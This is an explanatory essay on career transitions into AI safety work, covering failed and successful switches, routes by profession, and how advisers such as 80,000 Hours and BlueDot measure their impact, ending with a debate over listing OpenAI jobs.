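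*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a failed attempt to move into AI safety. A software developer in Canada, worn out by coding and alarmed by AI, took a master's degree at a school whose graduates often went into interesting policy jobs. Scholarships covered the cost. The developer wrote a thesis on how states could prepare for AI crises, sent a senior official research summaries every couple of weeks, and finished with a government internship. The developer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation affiliated with the International AI Safety Report that had a suitable vacancy. None of the applications led to an interview, and the developer gave up a year after the internship ended.

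The developer blames a shortage of jobs in Canada and a lack of direct policy experience, and had no good answer to an application question about the most impactful area of AI governance they had worked on. Jim kept his profession when he changed field, whereas the developer changed both at once and had to compete with people who had already worked in government. Changing one at a time is probably easier, though the designer, who also kept the same profession, hadn't yet found a job.

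Encouragement misled the developer, and may have misled the designer. Students and officials said the developer sounded extremely well qualified, and advisers told the designer that the field needed web design, although few such jobs were advertised. People who aren't hiring lose nothing by being encouraging. An invitation to interview or a small paid contract is much better evidence that a plan is working.

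Several people in the larger group of interviewees also stopped. Seven of the 18 had come to feel that they couldn't sustain the effort. Only three had won a transition grant or a paid fellowship. Anyone starting out would do well to decide first how many months and how much money they can spend, and to keep their job for as long as possible.

### Is three months enough?

Some career advisers believe driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months. They recommend reading for a couple of dozen hours, trying different kinds of work through small projects, talking to people in the field, applying early and publishing what you produce. Almost everyone they have advised who found a job did these things, but this doesn't show how many others did them without finding one.

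The timetable looks too optimistic. At the recommended half an hour a day, 24 hours of reading takes 48 days, more than half of the three months. Jim needed about 18 months, and the designer had no contract after six months. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises allowing about a year for learning and job hunting. Some employers also take months to decide, however quickly the applicant prepares. Three months is a reasonable target for learning the basics, making some contacts and sending a first round of applications, but it is dangerous to resign from a job relying on that timetable.

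Most of the advice is sound, particularly to talk to people early and apply before you feel ready. The advice to publish is more disputed. The hiring managers in Barnes' survey strongly encouraged applicants to show their work in public. The web designer doubted that this made sense for an operations specialist, and someone trying to hire generalists agreed. They thought applicants should instead show that they have succeeded at the kind of work the job involves. A recruiter's results are mostly confidential, so a recruiter might still have to write about recruitment to show this.

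One job seeker wrote *Stop applying and get to work* after about seven months of mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. It makes the more radical suggestion that people in the same position find something useful and do it without waiting for approval, provided they have savings and can motivate themselves. Five of the 18 career changers had done this, some by founding organisations or consultancies. This can produce a good sample of work, but a project that no employer or funder wants may leave its founder with less money and no better prospects. Asking three possible users whether they would use the result is a quick precaution.

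### How the route differs by profession

**Lawyers** can often start without leaving their firm. For example, they can gain relevant experience by advising clients on the EU AI Act, and publish articles about the problems they encounter. Their licence may not cover the country or kind of work they want, so this is worth checking early.

**Security professionals** need the least preparation, and should apply while they learn about AI.

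**Managers** have the most trouble with context, because employers want them to help decide strategy. Experienced operations staff are in short supply, but that doesn't help a manager who can't get past the first stage of hiring. 80,000 Hours thinks a top candidate might have run operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100. A manager can also start with a well-defined job that needs less context, such as building an IT system, and take on strategy later. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* describes a less direct path, from ten years as a school principal to work in learning and evaluation, and then, over about a year, into a full-time AI safety job.

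Academics can try AI safety work with the least disruption, since many can redirect their next paper, grant proposal or student project towards it while keeping their salary. They already have publications to show, but selectors for research fellowships may mark them down if their subject is far from the projects on offer. Those with permanent posts should ask for leave before resigning, because returning to academia from a think tank or company can be difficult.

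### Moving between research and policy

A researcher who moves into policy can still read a technical paper and notice when a proposed rule wouldn't work. But they have to learn how officials make decisions, who can block a proposal and how to write two pages instead of twenty. Their knowledge of current models also goes out of date quickly, and after a few years without running experiments they may struggle to return to research at the same level.

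Paul Christiano moved in this direction in 2024, when he left the research nonprofit he had founded to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. He was already one of the best-known researchers in the field, so the government had little reason to doubt his ability. The developer had a relevant degree but no comparable record in either field.

Policy specialists who move into technical work already know which results would matter to a regulator and can usually explain them well. They have to learn programming, machine learning and experimental design, which takes much longer than learning the basics of policy. They also give up contacts that lose value at each election, and often their seniority. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, worked on OpenAI's policy team before moving to Anthropic, where she trains models to have good character. Her route suggests looking for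 technical teams that need the knowledge a policy specialist already has. Jade Leung moved from governance work at OpenAI to the AI Security Institute, where she became chief technology officer, though that job also involves a lot of leadership.

Some people who switch tracks do similar work for a different employer and audience. After Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, he could speak more freely but no longer had access to the company's internal information.

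The developer compares people who know both fields to translators, who usually translate into their native language. By this reasoning, a research group should bring a researcher with policy experience when it meets officials, and a government department should bring a policy analyst who understands machine learning. An engineer who has studied policy and wants to switch could therefore look for a technical organisation that needs help dealing with government, rather than compete with career officials for a policy job.

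### What the advisers offer and how they count success

80,000 Hours publishes guides, runs a job board, offers advice calls and suggests candidates to employers. Probably Good also gives careers advice, but covers a broader range of causes. Successif, formerly EA Pathfinder, specialises in helping mid-career and senior professionals, and offers mentoring, workshops, peer support and help finding jobs. High Impact Professionals runs a six-week programme for experienced people, and BlueDot Impact runs courses.

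The simplest measure of an advice service is whether people liked it. In 2024, people who had an advice call with 80,000 Hours rated its usefulness at 6.03 out of 7 on average, according to the organisation's review of 2023 to mid-2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). Advisers also count career changes, because a useful conversation may not lead to a job.

80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity through its job board in 2024, when it listed 5,498 vacancies. It thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, because people report late or not at all. It applies a stricter test to the candidate searches it runs for employers, counting only placements in which the search made some difference. After 491 searches since 2023, it knew of 24 such placements, about one for every 20 searches. A search used to take two to five hours of staff time, so each placement took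 roughly 40 to 100 hours. Language models have since cut some searches to as little as five minutes.

High Impact Professionals estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes in 2025, along with about 70 pledges to donate. It values its counterfactual impact (the difference it made) at $2.5 million, or 16.2 times its costs. Those figures imply costs of about $154,000. Even if all of that went to career changes, it would be roughly $3,000 for each one, which is very cheap. But the multiplier depends on putting a dollar value on somebody's new career and guessing what they would have done otherwise.

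BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters criticises BlueDot for not defining an impactful role or explaining how it calculated the percentage. BlueDot has raised $35 million, so it could afford to do both. By Gertler's figures, about 14% of the people BlueDot has reached now work full-time in AI safety. Both percentages could be true if BlueDot counts jobs outside AI safety as impactful, or if many of the people it reached never finished a course.

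### Why it is hard to show that advice made a difference

Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person wouldn't have got there anyway and the employer wouldn't have found somebody equally good. Suppose an adviser truthfully reports 100 placements. If 70 of those people would have found similar jobs without help, and the employers of 20 others would have hired someone just as good, the adviser has added ten people to the field.

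People who seek advice are already interested, and often determined. In 2024, Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, made this point about his students. Researchers can survey people about what they would have done without the help, but most can only guess. They may also rate an organisation generously because it helped them for free.

Several organizations can also count the same person as a success. Jim used Successif, High Impact Professionals, 80,000 Hours and a network called Consultants for Impact, and took BlueDot courses. If all five counted him, one new operations director would appear as five career changes. There's no sign that they did, but the published totals don't rule it out. Jim says he wouldn't have gone to his first conference if Successif's adviser hadn't suggested it, and that conference led to much of what followed. He also doubts that he needed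 all of these activities.

Evidence from employers can partly answer the question. FarmKind, a charity that raises money for animal welfare, thanked Probably Good because FarmKind's first employee had heard of the charity there. 80,000 Hours once counted 15 placements in which the employer hadn't otherwise been considering the person it hired. These cases are more convincing than a satisfaction score, though the employers might have found other good candidates.

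Thomas-Walters audited 17 training programmes and fellowships, including BlueDot but none of the other four advisers. None of the programmes had published a comparison with people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. She suggests a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off with those who scored just below it. Scores are imprecise, so these applicants should be similar, and any sudden difference in later careers at the cut-off is probably due to the programme.

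80,000 Hours could test whether its advice calls help people move into AI safety by comparing applicants just above the cut-off for a call with those just below it. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications. Suppose that 18 months later 40% of the higher group worked in AI safety, compared with 35% of the lower group. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the five-point difference would be almost ten points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A reliable test would need about 1,500 people in each group, which is more than a full year of calls. Smaller advisers would have to pool their data. Some rejected applicants would also get advice elsewhere, which would make the calls look less useful than they are.

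Researchers can often find fellows' outcomes without a survey. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Chris Clay looked through the profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships. About 80% still worked in AI safety, and over 10% had done another fellowship. Clay asked for help estimating how many would have entered the field anyway, but Thomas-Walters found no sign that anyone had helped.

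Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, so it doesn't need every fellow to be someone who would otherwise have stayed out. He added that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail but hasn't published the results. Another commenter proposed choosing at random among the best applicants, and Kidd objected that this could give important places to weaker people when time is short. That is a fair objection to a randomised trial, but not to studying past applicants, which takes nobody's place away.

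Funders could insist on better evidence, but they also have reasons to be enthusiastic. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Hazell (2025) wrote that after two years at Coefficient Giving, he was surprised by the returns on these programmes. He and his colleagues have an emoji for celebrating fellowships whose applications have risen sharply. Application numbers measure demand for a programme rather than its effect on people's careers.

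### 80,000 Hours' turn to AI

80,000 Hours decided in early 2025 to focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. It had covered many causes but already ranked AI as the most pressing, and it thinks AGI could arrive by 2030. It built a section of its website about AI, gave AI jobs more prominence and spent less time finding jobs in areas such as global health and animal welfare. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) announced a new edition of its career guide with two extra chapters on AI.

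The change makes sense if 80,000 Hours is right about AI, and readers at least know its position. But an adviser that has already chosen a problem is less suitable for someone still deciding which one to work on. One recruitment specialist who commented on the interviews with career changers thought the shift would also worsen the bottleneck by sending more experienced people to organisations that already struggle to assess them. People unsure about AI would do better to also talk to Probably Good or to someone in the field they might leave.

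Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and an adviser has little reason to tell its main donor that the field has too many applicants. This doesn't mean that Coefficient dictates the advice, since staff at both organisations could have reached the same view of AI independently.

80,000 Hours has published some unflattering results. It admits that its review is more positive than a longer one would have been, partly because it's harder to write clearly about problems. But it also reports that it spent $4.8 million on paid marketing in two and a half years, concluded that the advertisements weren't attracting promising users cheaply enough, and cut annual marketing spending from about $3 million to $1 million. It disclosed this when it could have reported only its growing number of subscribers, which suggests that it cares about more than looking successful.

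### Should the job board list OpenAI?

In 2024, Raymond Arnold urged 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board, arguing that a listing lent credibility to a company he no longer trusted.

Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that a listing wasn't an endorsement of the employer. He shared some of Arnold's concerns, and said that 80,000 Hours had already restricted its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, dropping jobs with a looser connection to safety. He still expected the remaining jobs to be good opportunities to work on an important problem.

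Readers of *Talent needs in technical AI safety* disagreed along similar lines. One argued that if fewer safety-minded people want to work at OpenAI, each one who does becomes more valuable. Another replied that junior staff have almost no power to change the company and could do more good elsewhere. The first argument is stronger for a security engineer, who can protect a model without changing the company's strategy, than for someone who hopes to change how executives make decisions.

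The dispute also raised a possible conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its leader at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he served until 2021. There is no public evidence that the funder influenced the listings.

Barnes' reply is reasonable about individual jobs, since a bad employer can still offer useful work. It is less convincing about endorsement, because 80,000 Hours lists jobs it thinks could do good, and readers will naturally take a listing as advice to consider applying. Applicants can treat a listing as a judgement about the job, but they still have to judge the company themselves.
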